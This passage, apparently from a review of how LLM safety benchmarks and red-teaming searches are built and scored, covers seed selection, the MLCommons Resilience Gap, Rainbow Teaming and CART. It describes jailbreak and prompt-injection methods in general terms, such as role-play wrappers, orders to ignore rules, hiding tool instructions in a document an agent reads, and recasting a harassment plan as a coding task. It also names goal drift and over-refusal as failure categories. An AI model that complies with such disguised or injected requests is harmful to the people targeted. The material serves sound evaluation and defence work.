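Li and colleagues removed prompts that were empty, not in English, very short or very long. These filters do not check whether a prompt is harmful. One harmless prompt in the pool asks for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2, and a safe answer to it does not show that a model would refuse a harmful request.

Harmless prompts lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). If 30% of a pool is harmless and a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of the rest, its ASR is 7% instead of 10%. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and found that the average severity of their final answers ranged from 1.01 to 1.09 on a scale of 1 to 5. These averages would have been low anyway because of refusals and because severity was averaged over 20 kinds of harm, most of which do not apply to any given prompt. Harmless prompts lower the averages further and make the models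 harder to tell apart. Vague prompts, such as some of ALERT's, make the judge's verdicts less consistent.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the single requests for harm. They sent the existing conversations to seven commercial models and kept those that succeeded often enough, which for two of the datasets meant against at least two models. A filter like this removes harmless conversations, but it also removes harmful ones that nearly all the models resisted, so the remaining pool makes models look less safe than the original would have.

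Filtering by results also depends on the judge, which in this case was Llama Guard. Song and colleagues later compared Llama Guard with human labels on replies from five models and found that it wrongly flagged between 0% and 60% of the safe replies, depending on the model. A harmless conversation can pass the filter if the judge makes that mistake often enough.

### Balancing the categories

If an evaluator merges JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, HarmBench's 400 text requests and ALERT's roughly 15,000 plain prompts, ALERT makes up 97% of the about 15,500 seeds. Adding ALERT's 30,000 disguised prompts would raise its share to 99%. Unless the evaluator corrects this imbalance, a score on the merged pool will almost entirely reflect performance on ALERT.

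If the evaluator can run 500 seeds and samples them in proportion to benchmark size, about 484 will come from ALERT, 13 from HarmBench and 3 from JailbreakBench. Likewise, a small hazard category with 100 seeds in the merged pool would supply only about three of the 500. If a model would give unsafe replies to a fifth of the requests in that category, the chance that none of the three seeds draws an unsafe reply is $0.8^3$, or 51%.

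Equal sampling takes the same number of seeds from every category. With 25 categories in the aligned taxonomy, each supplies 20 seeds. If each seed has a 20% chance of exposing a weakness in its category, the chance of missing that weakness falls to $0.8^{20}$, about 1%.

The choice also changes the overall score, which is a weighted average of the rates for the individual categories:

$$R=\sum_{c} w_c\,r_c$$

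Here $r_c$ is the rate of unsafe replies in category $c$ and $w_c$ is its weight. Proportional sampling makes $w_c$ the category's share of the pool, which is how Tedeschi and colleagues weight ALERT's overall score. Equal sampling gives every category the same weight. If a model fails on 2% of a category with 3,000 seeds and 30% of one with 100, the proportional score is 2.9% and the equal score is 16%.

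The score from proportional sampling depends on how many prompts the benchmark's makers happened to collect in each category, and the score from equal sampling depends on how finely they divided the categories, so neither measures how often a model fails in use. ALERT splits hate speech into eight categories, so equal weights would make hate speech a quarter of its total. An evaluator who knows how often a product's users make each kind of request can weight the categories by those frequencies. Otherwise, equal sampling is usually better for finding weaknesses, provided the evaluator also reports each category's failure rate.

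ALERT can still dominate the pool when seeds are sampled equally by category. If a category has 10 seeds from JailbreakBench, 40 from HarmBench and 500 from ALERT, a random draw of 20 would contain about 18 from ALERT, one or two from HarmBench and usually none from JailbreakBench. The evaluator also has to sample by source within each category, for example by taking six or seven seeds from each benchmark.

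The balance can also shift after selection. Song and colleagues measured evenness with a normalised entropy,

$$D=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the prompts in category $i$ and $K$ is the number of categories, 26 in this case. $D$ is 1 when all the categories are the same size and 0 when one of them holds everything. MultiBreak scored 0.94, and four earlier sets of conversations scored between 0.68 and 0.84. However, MultiBreak's test generators kept only conversations that succeeded as attacks, which favoured some hazards over others. Fraud and market deception fell from 20% of the original requests to 9% of the finished benchmark, while risky medical, legal and similar advice rose from 8% to 25%. An evaluator who balances the seeds should therefore count the categories again once the tests exist.

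### Held-out seeds and source records

If an evaluator tunes a test generator, a judge or a defence on the same seeds used to measure it, the result will look better than it should. The evaluator must therefore keep some seeds out of the tuning, and should choose them after removing duplicates so that copies of the same seed don't land on both sides of the split. HarmBench seeds already carry a validation or test label, which a random split of the merged pool would ignore.

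Li and colleagues held out about 2,000 of their 43,000 prompts, sampled from all seven sources, and kept four other sources, including AdvBench, out of the main pool. The first set tests whether a result holds for new prompts from familiar sources, and the second tests whether it holds for prompts that other people collected. Results on the two sets can differ a good deal. A method that Li and colleagues developed on the main pool to make models safer cut one model's unsafe outputs by 30.5% on the first set and 48.0% on the second.

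The second set is not fully independent of the main pool, because JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, both in that pool, together took up to 43 requests from AdvBench. That is too few to explain the results, but splitting by benchmark name does not prevent such overlap.

This is one reason to record each seed's original source as well as the benchmark that supplied it. JailbreakBench makes this easy with its source field. Song and colleagues list 55 requests from JailbreakBench, the same number that Chao and colleagues mark as original, so they probably used that field to leave out the borrowed ones. ALERT has no such field, and none of the fields that Babelscape lists distinguishes the crowdworkers' prompts from those made with templates.

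The record for each seed should include its licence, dataset version, original identifier and any changes to the wording. The version matters because datasets can change. For example, the access terms for *alert v2* allow the data to be modified in response to take-down requests. The evaluator should start this record when importing the seeds, because it is very hard to reconstruct after merging.

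### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, selected its seeds partly by how models responded to them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, started from about 12,000 public practice prompts belonging to AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. They selected seeds in this order:

1. They sent the prompts to 12 varied systems, and an automated judge assessed the replies.
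2. Within each hazard, they kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of the 12.
3. They ranked those prompts by the number of safe replies and took the top 75.
4. Two people chose 24 of the 75, favouring prompts that were short, direct, grammatically clear and easy to adapt.

The pool has 264 seeds, 24 for each of eleven hazards. The team left out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice, because its safety standard permits full answers there if the model adds a disclaimer.

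Prompts that pass the two-reply rule can draw unsafe replies. The ranking favours prompts that most systems handle safely, so that there is safe behaviour for an attack to undo. Because the prompts are public, models may have trained on them, and MLCommons plans to draw future seeds from its hidden test set.

#### Paired tests and the Resilience Gap

The team tested eight models with downloadable weights, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. Each model received every seed unchanged and in adapted forms. The results cover 11 known attack techniques, since the judge could not handle a twelfth. The judge scored whether a reply treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. For most hazards, a reply counted as unsafe if it received the top score on either measure.

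The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of replies that the judge labels safe. The same seeds are used with and without the attack, so a large gap between the two NVRs cannot arise just because the attacked prompts covered harder subjects. The attack success rate (ASR) alone would also count unsafe replies that the model would have given without the attack.

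Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points:

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Unsafe, unchanged seeds (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
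| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format drew them 32.8% of the time. Attacks that used encoding, small changes to the text or direct orders to ignore the rules drew them 12% to 15% of the time.

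Nearly all the measured harm from these attacks came from the three smaller models, which had a mean gap of about 21 points. For the overall average to be 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged about zero. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to generate one of the attacks and to choose the attack settings, which may have inflated its gap.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps: they gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain seeds. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise the attack and refuse because of it, fail to understand the disguised request, or give a disguised reply that the judge fails to understand. Only the first would be a real defence, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

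#### Judge error

The team checked the judge against 859 replies with human labels, most of them from a single person. The judge labeled 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would flag at least that share of replies even from a perfectly safe model, yet the reported unsafe rates are 11% and 19%. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than the typical benchmark reply, which may often be a plain refusal. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and nobody can use these error rates to correct the scores.

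The paired design removes judge error only if the judge is equally accurate on replies to plain and disguised seeds. If it wrongly flagged 3% of safe replies to plain seeds and 10% of safe replies to disguised ones, a seven-point gap would appear even if every reply were safe. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the error may vary between conditions and say that the unsafe rates are not precise estimates.

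#### The baseline depends on the panel

Every selected seed had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of the 12 screening systems, so the panel's unsafe reply rate on these seeds was at least 16.7%. Requiring at least four would have raised that minimum to 33%. StrongREJECT has the opposite bias. All nine models used in its development refused every request in it, so a negative gap would be almost impossible. A baseline from seeds chosen in either way is a poor estimate of how often a model fails on harmful requests in general.

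Which systems are on the panel matters as much as the number of replies the rule requires. If two of the 12 systems answer almost anything, nearly every prompt passes the two-reply rule. The ranking then picks the prompts that the other ten handled safely, so a well-trained model will have a very low baseline. If the panel has no such systems, the same rule picks prompts on which the better models differ, and the baseline will be higher. Maple and colleagues do not name the 12 systems, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the panel they used, or whether any of the eight tested models was also used to select the seeds.

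The violent crime seeds had drawn unsafe replies from at least 16.7% of the panel, but when the eight tested models answered the 24 seeds, only three of their 192 replies (1.56%) were unsafe. This difference suggests that the panel differed from the tested models or that chance played a large part.

Judge error could account for some of the drop. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, with independent errors, and all 12 systems answer a prompt safely, the chance of two or more false alarms is about 12%. AILuminate has about 1,000 practice prompts per hazard if they are evenly spread, so false alarms alone could supply more than the 75 candidates needed. The ranking would put most of these prompts at the top, because the judge would mark nearly all their other replies safe. The two reviewers would still make sure that the requests were harmful, but the evidence that such requests can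 draw unsafe replies would be false.

The baseline largely determines which hazards appear most vulnerable. Under attack, all 11 hazards have similar rates, between 14.8% and 22.7%. The gaps between these rates and the baselines vary much more, mainly because the baselines do. The gap is largest for violent crimes, which have the lowest baseline, and smallest for sexual content, which has the highest. Maple and colleagues caution that the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard and that hazards with high baselines have less room to rise. Testing a random sample of the 12,000 prompts alongside the 264 seeds would show how much of the pattern comes from the selection.

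#### Short, direct seeds

The reviewers preferred short, direct prompts because the same attack has to work on every seed, and a long or badly written request can break when a program encodes it or inserts it into a template. Replies to clear requests are also easier to judge.

But this preference leaves out requests that depend on a document, requests whose purpose emerges only from the details, and requests worded as clumsily as those of many real users. Those may be harder for a model to recognise as harmful, even without an attack. Short, direct requests are probably the easiest to recognise, which lowers the baseline and leaves more room for a disguise to have an effect. The gap may therefore be larger for these seeds than for harmful requests in general. An evaluator could test this by adding a second group of seeds, such as HarmBench's contextual requests, and reporting its gap separately.

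## How does a seed become a test, and what does adaptation find?

An evaluator can replay a seed unchanged or adapt it in one of two ways. The first is to apply the same fixed set of transformations to every seed, regardless of how the target model responds. The second is search, in which the evaluator uses the results of earlier tests to choose what to try next. Search usually finds the most failures, but its results are the hardest to compare across models because each model gets different tests.

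### Fixed transformations

Replay gives every model the same test and needs only one reply per seed, but it covers only one wording of each request. Applying a fixed set of transformations to each seed adds more wordings. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and changes each one in 20 ways, such as translating it into a less common language, adding technical terms or using an unusual dialect, which produces 8,800 more tests. In trials with more than 50 models, some of these changes markedly affected how often the models complied.

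Every model still gets the same tests, so an evaluator can compare the rate of unsafe replies for each transformation with the rate for the unchanged seeds, as the MLCommons benchmark does. But the 8,800 tests add no new subjects, and the 21 versions of a request are not independent evidence. Each version is also another attempt, so the share of requests that draw at least one unsafe reply would tend to rise even if the changes had no effect.

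Someone also has to write the list of transformations in advance, so it contains only known techniques. Tedeschi and colleagues used four to make ALERT's disguised prompts, and a developer can train a model to resist all four. A search isn't limited to a fixed list, and it can keep rewriting a test until a version works.

### Search with an archive

A search that rewards only success tends to settle on a few tricks, as Perez and colleagues found with their "invisible" questions. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this effect by training a test generator to attack a small chatbot. After 12 rounds, the success rate of the generator's first attack on a request had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points across three runs. Its attacks on any one request had also become more alike, with the average distance between their embeddings falling to 61–63%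 of its starting value.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, counter this with an archive. The archive is a grid with a row for each hazard category and a column for each style of attack, and each cell keeps only the strongest test found so far for that combination. Theirs had ten rows and ten columns, but four cells are enough to show how it works. The numbers here are invented, and each is the judge's confidence that the reply to the test was unsafe:

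| | Role play | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | Test A (0.9) | Test B (0.2) |
| **Harassment** | Test C (0.7) | Test D (0.1) |

The program picks a random test to rewrite, such as A, and a cell to improve, such as harassment with misspelling. It favours cells with low scores. The test generator changes A's subject from fraud to harassment and its style from role play to misspelling, which gives test E. If E's wording is too close to A's, the program discards E. Otherwise, the target model answers E, and the judge compares this reply with the reply to D, the test currently in that cell. If the reply to E is less safe, E replaces D.

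Suppose E scores 0.4. A search that kept only the four highest scores overall would probably soon hold four versions of A. The archive keeps E because E only has to score higher than D, and E can later be the starting point for a better test in another cell. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the search did worse when it did not use earlier tests, and also when it rewrote tests only within their own cells.

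The first seeds were prompts written by a language model, but benchmark seeds can fill the grid instead. One run produced 1,000 tests from JailbreakBench, ten for each of its 100 harmful requests. These tests led to more successful attacks, on more of the requests, than two versions of an older search method. The target model answered each test four times, and a test counted as a success if any reply was harmful.

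*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the rule for keeping tests. Its archive keeps every test that scores above 0.6, so test E would not get in, while the cell for fraud and role play could hold hundreds. Each archive started with 100 prompts from a published benchmark. After 1,000 rounds against one model, the new method had about 10,400 tests, compared with 100 for the original. This difference comes mostly from the rule, since an archive with 100 cells and one test per cell cannot hold more than 100. Both methods produced about the same variety of wording.

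The grid guarantees variety only along the dimensions its designers choose, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define these by hand. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) built on RainbowPlus by also varying who seems to be asking, for example a political strategist or a yoga instructor. This raised the success rate without reducing variety, though the size of the gain depended on the persona.

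#### What a search's success rate means

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the tests in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives drew unsafe replies from two Llama models, and about 98% did so from two other small models. These rates cover only the best 100 tests from those rounds, which each archive kept. Dang and colleagues ran the original method for 1,000 rounds against a slightly later Llama model, with a different judge, and got between 36% and 47%, depending on the starting prompts. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on how the evaluator sets up the search.

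A high success rate can also hide differences between models. In tests on ten small open models, RainbowPlus succeeded at least once for 79% to 98% of HarmBench's 400 text requests, depending on the model. The unchanged requests worked 0.8% to 65.8% of the time on the same models. Replaying the unchanged requests separated the models much more clearly, although RainbowPlus's search found far more failures.

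Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why this matters. Suppose an attack works on 90% of tries against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If the attack instead works on 85% of tries against the safe model, the factor is only $0.15/0.1 = 1.5$. The success rate against the unsafe model is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone cannot show how informative the attack is.

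A low success rate does not always show that a model is safe, either. RainbowPlus succeeded on only 6% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial model from 2025, while an older method with a practice stage beforehand reached 20.5%. RainbowPlus's lower rate therefore partly reflects a weaker search.

### How CART chooses and builds a test

*CART*, short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, Microsoft Research, September 2026), uses a whole seed pool as the starting point for a search. It keeps a record of every test rather than an archive of winners, and uses that record to choose what kind of failure to look for next.

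Each seed in CART's pool has the same fields:

- where it came from, including the source's name and the seed's original identifier
- a risk category and a capability category
- the attack pattern and the prompt to send
- the failure to look for and a rubric for the judge

The 12 risk categories are kinds of failure, so they are broader than the hazard categories in HarmBench or ALERT. They include jailbreak susceptibility and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in untrusted text), but also hallucination (stating invented facts) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The nine capability categories describe the ability a test exercises, such as reasoning or tool governance (using tools only as authorized).

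One round of testing has seven steps:

1. The program reads its record of earlier tests, failures and scores in each risk category.
2. It chooses a risk category and one of 12 strategies.
3. If seed retrieval is switched on, it looks for a related seed.
4. The test generator writes a new test and an example of a safe reply. It sees the category, the strategy, earlier results and any seed, and it must make the test differ from recent ones in setting, language, format or similar ways.
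5. The target model replies. If it is an agent (a model that can use tools), it can also act through simulated tools.
6. The judge decides whether the target failed, and rates the failure's severity, how widely it could cause harm, how reliably it would recur, and the judge's own confidence.
7. The program combines these ratings into a risk score out of 5, saves the record and starts again. A test that the target passes scores 0.

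#### How past results steer the search

CART begins by testing each risk category once. After that it chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a way to divide a budget between options whose success rates are unknown. For a category $r$ with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures so far, the program draws a random number

$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r+1,\; n_r-f_r+1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. The Beta distribution represents the failure rates that are plausible given the results so far. Its average is $(f_r+1)/(n_r+2)$, and it generally gets narrower as tests accumulate. Here are three of CART's categories with invented histories:

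| Category | Tests | Failures | Distribution | Average | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 20 | 8 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 | About 64% |
| Goal drift | 1 | 0 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | About 36% |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 1 | Beta(2, 20) | 0.09 | Under 1% |

Goal drift, in which an agent pursues a different aim from the user's, has produced no failures, but it still has a good chance of being selected because one test is too few to estimate its true failure rate well. If the next goal-drift test also finds no failure, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 3) and the chance falls to about 22%, whereas a failure would make it Beta(2, 2) and raise the chance to about 63%. Prompt injection will rarely be selected again, even though a 5% failure rate could be serious in a real product.

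In one run of 99 tests, the initial scan of 12 tests found no failures. The 13th test found one, and CART then sent 58 of the 87 tests after the scan (67%) to just two categories.

A search can also keep its subject fixed. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) also learns from earlier results, but when it runs on HarmBench, it must keep the given request and choose only the technique, from a sample of 500. Every success therefore concerns a harm in HarmBench, whereas CART can start with a request about fraud and end up testing how well a model admits uncertainty.

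#### Seed lineage

CART labels every test with its lineage, a record of how the test relates to the seed pool:

- **Seed replay:** the stored prompt, sent unchanged.
- **Seed adaptation:** a test that uses a seed under the strategy called grounded retrieval, which the program schedules for every fourth test.
- **Seed expansion:** a test that uses a seed under any other strategy.
- **Self-generated:** a test with no seed.

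These labels let an evaluator trace a failure back to a published request, which helps when checking whether the target model may have seen that request in training. They do not measure how much the test differs from its seed, because the program assigns them from the strategy and source fields without comparing the texts. A "seed adaptation" might keep nearly all of its seed or almost none.

Before describing a search as based on a benchmark, an evaluator should also count how many tests are labeled as using a seed and how many as self-generated. Zhang and colleagues gave one run of 41 tests access to seeds from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AgentHarm. Only four of the tests used a seed, and the other 37 were self-generated. The paper does not report these counts for the main experiments.

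### What CART found

The experiments drew on three families of seeds:

| Family | Sources | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 57 case studies from MITRE ATLAS, 10 cases based on the OWASP list, 9 others | 76 |
| JAH | 100 from JailbreakBench, 400 from HarmBench, 260 from AgentHarm | 760 |
| Agentic | 2,000 from Agent Security Bench, 1,054 from InjecAgent, 200 written internally | 3,254 |

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the OWASP list covers common security risks in applications built on language models. The "A" in JAH stands for AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks. It does not stand for ALERT, which CART does not use. The JAH experiments sent AgentHarm's tasks as ordinary text, without tools. Only the agentic family used the simulated tools.

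The seven target models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Claude generated all the adaptive tests and Gemini judged all the replies, so each helped test itself. The baseline replayed the stored prompts with the same judge and rubric.

Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive testing found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score than replay for every target with an available baseline. On JAH, GLM's failure rate was 15 percentage points higher under adaptive testing than under replay. Claude looked robust under replay but had a large gap between the two methods. Grok's gap was smaller because replay had already exposed more of its failures. The agentic family had the largest gaps because replay found almost no failures there.

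Zhang and colleagues also treat the similar patterns in failure rates and risk scores as a sign that the results are consistent. But every pass scores 0, so a target's average risk score is its failure rate multiplied by the average score of its failures. The two measures would usually rise together even if the average failure were no more serious.

Some individual examples are persuasive. One AgentHarm seed is a request for help harassing a named person through their employer, and the target model refused it. The test generator turned the same plan into an unfinished programming task with a deadline, and the target model completed the code. The intended harm had not changed, so replaying the original seed had missed a real weakness.

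In an agentic example, the target model refused a seed that openly described a malicious tool. The adapted version hid the tool's instructions in a document that the agent had to read, and the agent registered the tool. A filter then blocked the agent's final reply, so a judge given only the reply would have recorded a pass. However, the original seed also contained a warning not to act on untrusted content. If many other agentic seeds contain similar warnings, they may partly explain why replay found so little.

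#### Gaps in the capability results

Zhang and colleagues also broke down the JAH risk scores by capability. This table summarises their results for the seven targets:

| Capability | Average risk in adaptive tests, lowest to highest | Targets with a replay result | Targets with higher risk in adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain judgement | 0.06 to 3.07 | 7 | 5 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 to 2.85 | 7 | 5 |
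| Tool governance | 0.00 to 1.19 | 7 | 3 |
| Cross-lingual robustness | 0.39 to 3.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Factuality | 0.11 to 3.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to unusual text | 0.00 to 1.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Openness about the model's origins | 0.00 to 2.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 0.00 to 3.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-correction | 0.64 to 3.44 | 0 | No comparison |

Only the first three capabilities have replay results for all seven targets. Across these 21 comparisons, adaptive tests found higher risk than replay in 13 and lower risk in eight. This is a much weaker pattern than the overall result, in which adaptive tests found higher risk every time.

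The rest of the gain may come from testing different areas, which probably explains much of Gemini's apparent rise in risk. In three areas tested both ways, Gemini's adaptive and replay scores were 0.64 and 0.66 for domain judgement, 0.77 and 0.57 for instruction following, and 0 and 0.26 for tool governance. Yet Gemini was among the most exposed models in the adaptive JAH tests overall. Its high scores were in areas such as cross-lingual robustness (3.52) and openness about its origins (2.94), which replay had not tested for Gemini.

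Replaying the same file should cover the same capabilities every time, but Claude has replay results for eight capabilities and the other six targets have them for only three. The replay runs may have used different seeds for different targets, or the labels may have varied. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of tests behind each score, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

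### How much depends on the test generator and the judge?

A separate experiment paired each of the seven models as test generator with each of the seven as judge. Kimi was the target in all 49 runs, which used the Frontier seeds. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%.

To see which role mattered more, Zhang and colleagues divided up the variation between the 49 rates. If $x_{ij}$ is the rate with generator $i$ and judge $j$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average for generator $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all 49 rates, the share due to the generator is

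$$\frac{7\sum_i(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The choice of test generator explained 73.9% of the variation, and the choice of judge 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings and from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pair.

Most of the generator effect comes from GPT-5.5, which averaged 57.8% as a test generator, while the other six models averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. Without GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives about 40% for the generator and 22% for the judge. The generator still matters more than the judge, but the original figures would probably mislead anyone choosing among the other six models.

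The choice of judge could also make a large difference in individual cases. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, the failure rate was 27.7% when Claude was the judge and 77.0% when Gemini was. The judge's feedback also influences which tests come next, so this gap does not measure strictness alone.

The pairing used in the main experiments, Claude as generator and Gemini as judge, found failures in 9.7% of tests on Kimi. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 raised the rate to 77.0%, with the same target, judge and seed pool. The lower rate shows how much a search can miss when its test generator is poorly suited to the task, and neither rate measures how safe Kimi is.

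Longer runs do not solve this problem, because a stable failure rate can still depend heavily on the choice of judge. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, the average failure rate across the seven judges rose only from 57.7% to 57.8% between 225 and 285 tests, but the judges' individual rates settled at very different levels.

#### Can the judge be trusted on adapted tests?

Zhang and colleagues had six language models review 282 judgments from a run in which Kimi was generator, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with the pass or fail verdict 98.9% of the time, but they may have shared Kimi's mistakes because they could see its judgments and were language models themselves. The review did not cover verdicts from Gemini, the judge in the main experiments.

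*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that an automated judge can do well on ordinary replies and much worse on replies to attacks. The paper attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked harmful. People rated only 1,437 of these replies, about 22%, as harmful. This share would vary with the attacks and models, and it doesn't measure how Gemini performs.

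A search can make judge errors more common. If a judge often mistakes cautious answers in one category for failures, Thompson sampling will treat that category as a weakness and send more tests there. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* reduces this risk by using one judge to guide the search and another to measure the final result. CART uses the same judge for both.

### Is the comparison with replay fair?

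CART's adaptive runs had 1,000 tests each on the Frontier and JAH families, although those families contain only 76 and 760 seeds. Running more tests does not by itself raise the failure rate, but it gives the search more chances to find where failures are common. Replay used seeds in dataset order, while CART selected them by risk category and random sampling.

Concentrating tests on a model's weak categories can greatly raise its overall failure rate. Suppose a target model fails 50% of tests in two categories and 5% in the other ten. With equal numbers of tests in all 12, the overall rate is 12.5%. If 67% of the tests go to the two weak categories, as in CART's run of 99 tests, the rate almost triples to about 35%, even though the model is the same and the tests are no better.

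Many of the failures were also unrelated to the harm requested in the seeds. In the JAH tests, the categories with high failure rates included over-refusal, hallucination, poor calibration of uncertainty and false or improper claims about the model's identity. Jailbreak susceptibility, the main subject of JailbreakBench and HarmBench, had one of the lowest rates. The failures in the high-rate categories can matter to a developer, but replaying harmful requests would rarely reveal them. Replaying a harmful request cannot reveal over-refusal, for example, because refusing it is the right response. The adaptive tests therefore had more ways to find a failure than the replayed ones.

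An evaluator can prevent this by checking that each adapted test keeps the seed's aim. *DARWIN* (2026) uses a separate model to compare the original request with the rewritten one, which passes only if it keeps every essential part of the aim. Sharing a topic is not enough, and doubtful cases fail. CART's test generator is told to preserve the seed's risk mechanism, but its judge counts any safety vulnerability or "capability gap" in the reply. A fairer comparison would count only the tests that pass a check like DARWIN's and report failures on the other tests separately.

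Also, no experiment isolates the value of learning from results. CART differs from replay in that a capable model rewrites the tests and earlier results guide the choice of tests. If the same model rewrote seeds at random, without seeing any results, it might find nearly as many failures. Repeated replay would be another useful control, since Chouldechova and colleagues showed that asking the same question many times can rival sophisticated attacks. Deng and colleagues made their comparison fairer by giving every version of their method the same seeds, up to 150 from HarmBench.

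Other work supports the claim that adaptation finds failures that replay misses. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) used automatic tools to rewrite prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions. The average danger score for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools optimised for that same score, so some of the rise may come from exploiting the judge, but a change this large is unlikely to be entirely judge error.

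CART's results are therefore good evidence that some models have weaknesses the original prompts do not expose, but they are weak evidence of how large the difference is. Zhang and colleagues say that the failure rates do not estimate how often failures occur in use, and that the results lack confidence intervals and matched runs. A developer can still act on a single confirmed failure without knowing how common it is.

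The developer can also use the failures as new seeds, replaying them after each update to see whether a fix worked. They are less suitable for ranking models, because a search against one model keeps the tests that model fails. Replaying those tests on a second model will tend to make the first look worse, even if the two are equally safe.

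## Do benchmark seeds cover more than hand-written ones?

Public benchmarks and hand-written seeds mostly cover different things. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and ALERT contain many kinds of harmful request, but nearly all are single English messages from a user. Seeds that a team writes for a particular evaluation can test conduct that nobody asks for, such as a model deceiving a user who gave it an ordinary task. No published experiment appears to compare how much each kind of seed finds with the same budget, so the evidence on which covers more is indirect.

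HarmBench's makers wrote their requests by hand too. "Hand-written" here means written for one evaluation rather than for general use.

### What coverage can mean

Coverage can only be measured against a list of things to cover. If the list has $M$ entries and a pool has at least one seed for $m$ of them, the pool's coverage is $m/M$. The entries may be hazard categories, intents (the distinct things requesters want), techniques, languages, or forms of interaction, such as single messages and long conversations.

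Suppose pool A has 1,000 prompts, made by putting the names of the 50 US states into 20 templates. Changing the state does not change what the requester wants, so the pool has only 20 intents. Pool B has 100 prompts, each asking for something different:

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hazard categories | 10 | 5 |
| Intents | 20 | 100 |
| Techniques | 1 | 4 |
| Languages | 1 | 2 |

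If a model gives unsafe replies for 5% of all intents, and each pool's intents are a random sample, the chance that pool A's 20 intents include at least one of these is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. For pool B's 100 intents, the chance is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99%. However, pool A has twice as many hazard categories, and its 50 prompts per intent give a better estimate of how often the model fails on each intent.

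Coverage also depends on combinations. Ten hazards, ten techniques, five languages and two forms of interaction make 1,000 combinations. A pool of plain English messages can cover at most ten of them. Translating those messages into the other four languages raises the total to 50, but the pool still has no disguised requests in any language.

A list of categories can also be too coarse. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories a search finds failures in, so one failure in each would earn the top score. It also reports a novelty score, which measures how far new tests are from known seeds or public benchmark patterns.

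Some researchers count an entry as covered only if a test for it succeeds, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) do in *AUTOPI* for prompt injection (hidden instruction) techniques. This measure depends on the target model as well as the tests, and it would be zero for a model that resisted every test. An evaluator should therefore report both how many entries they tested and how many of those had a successful test.

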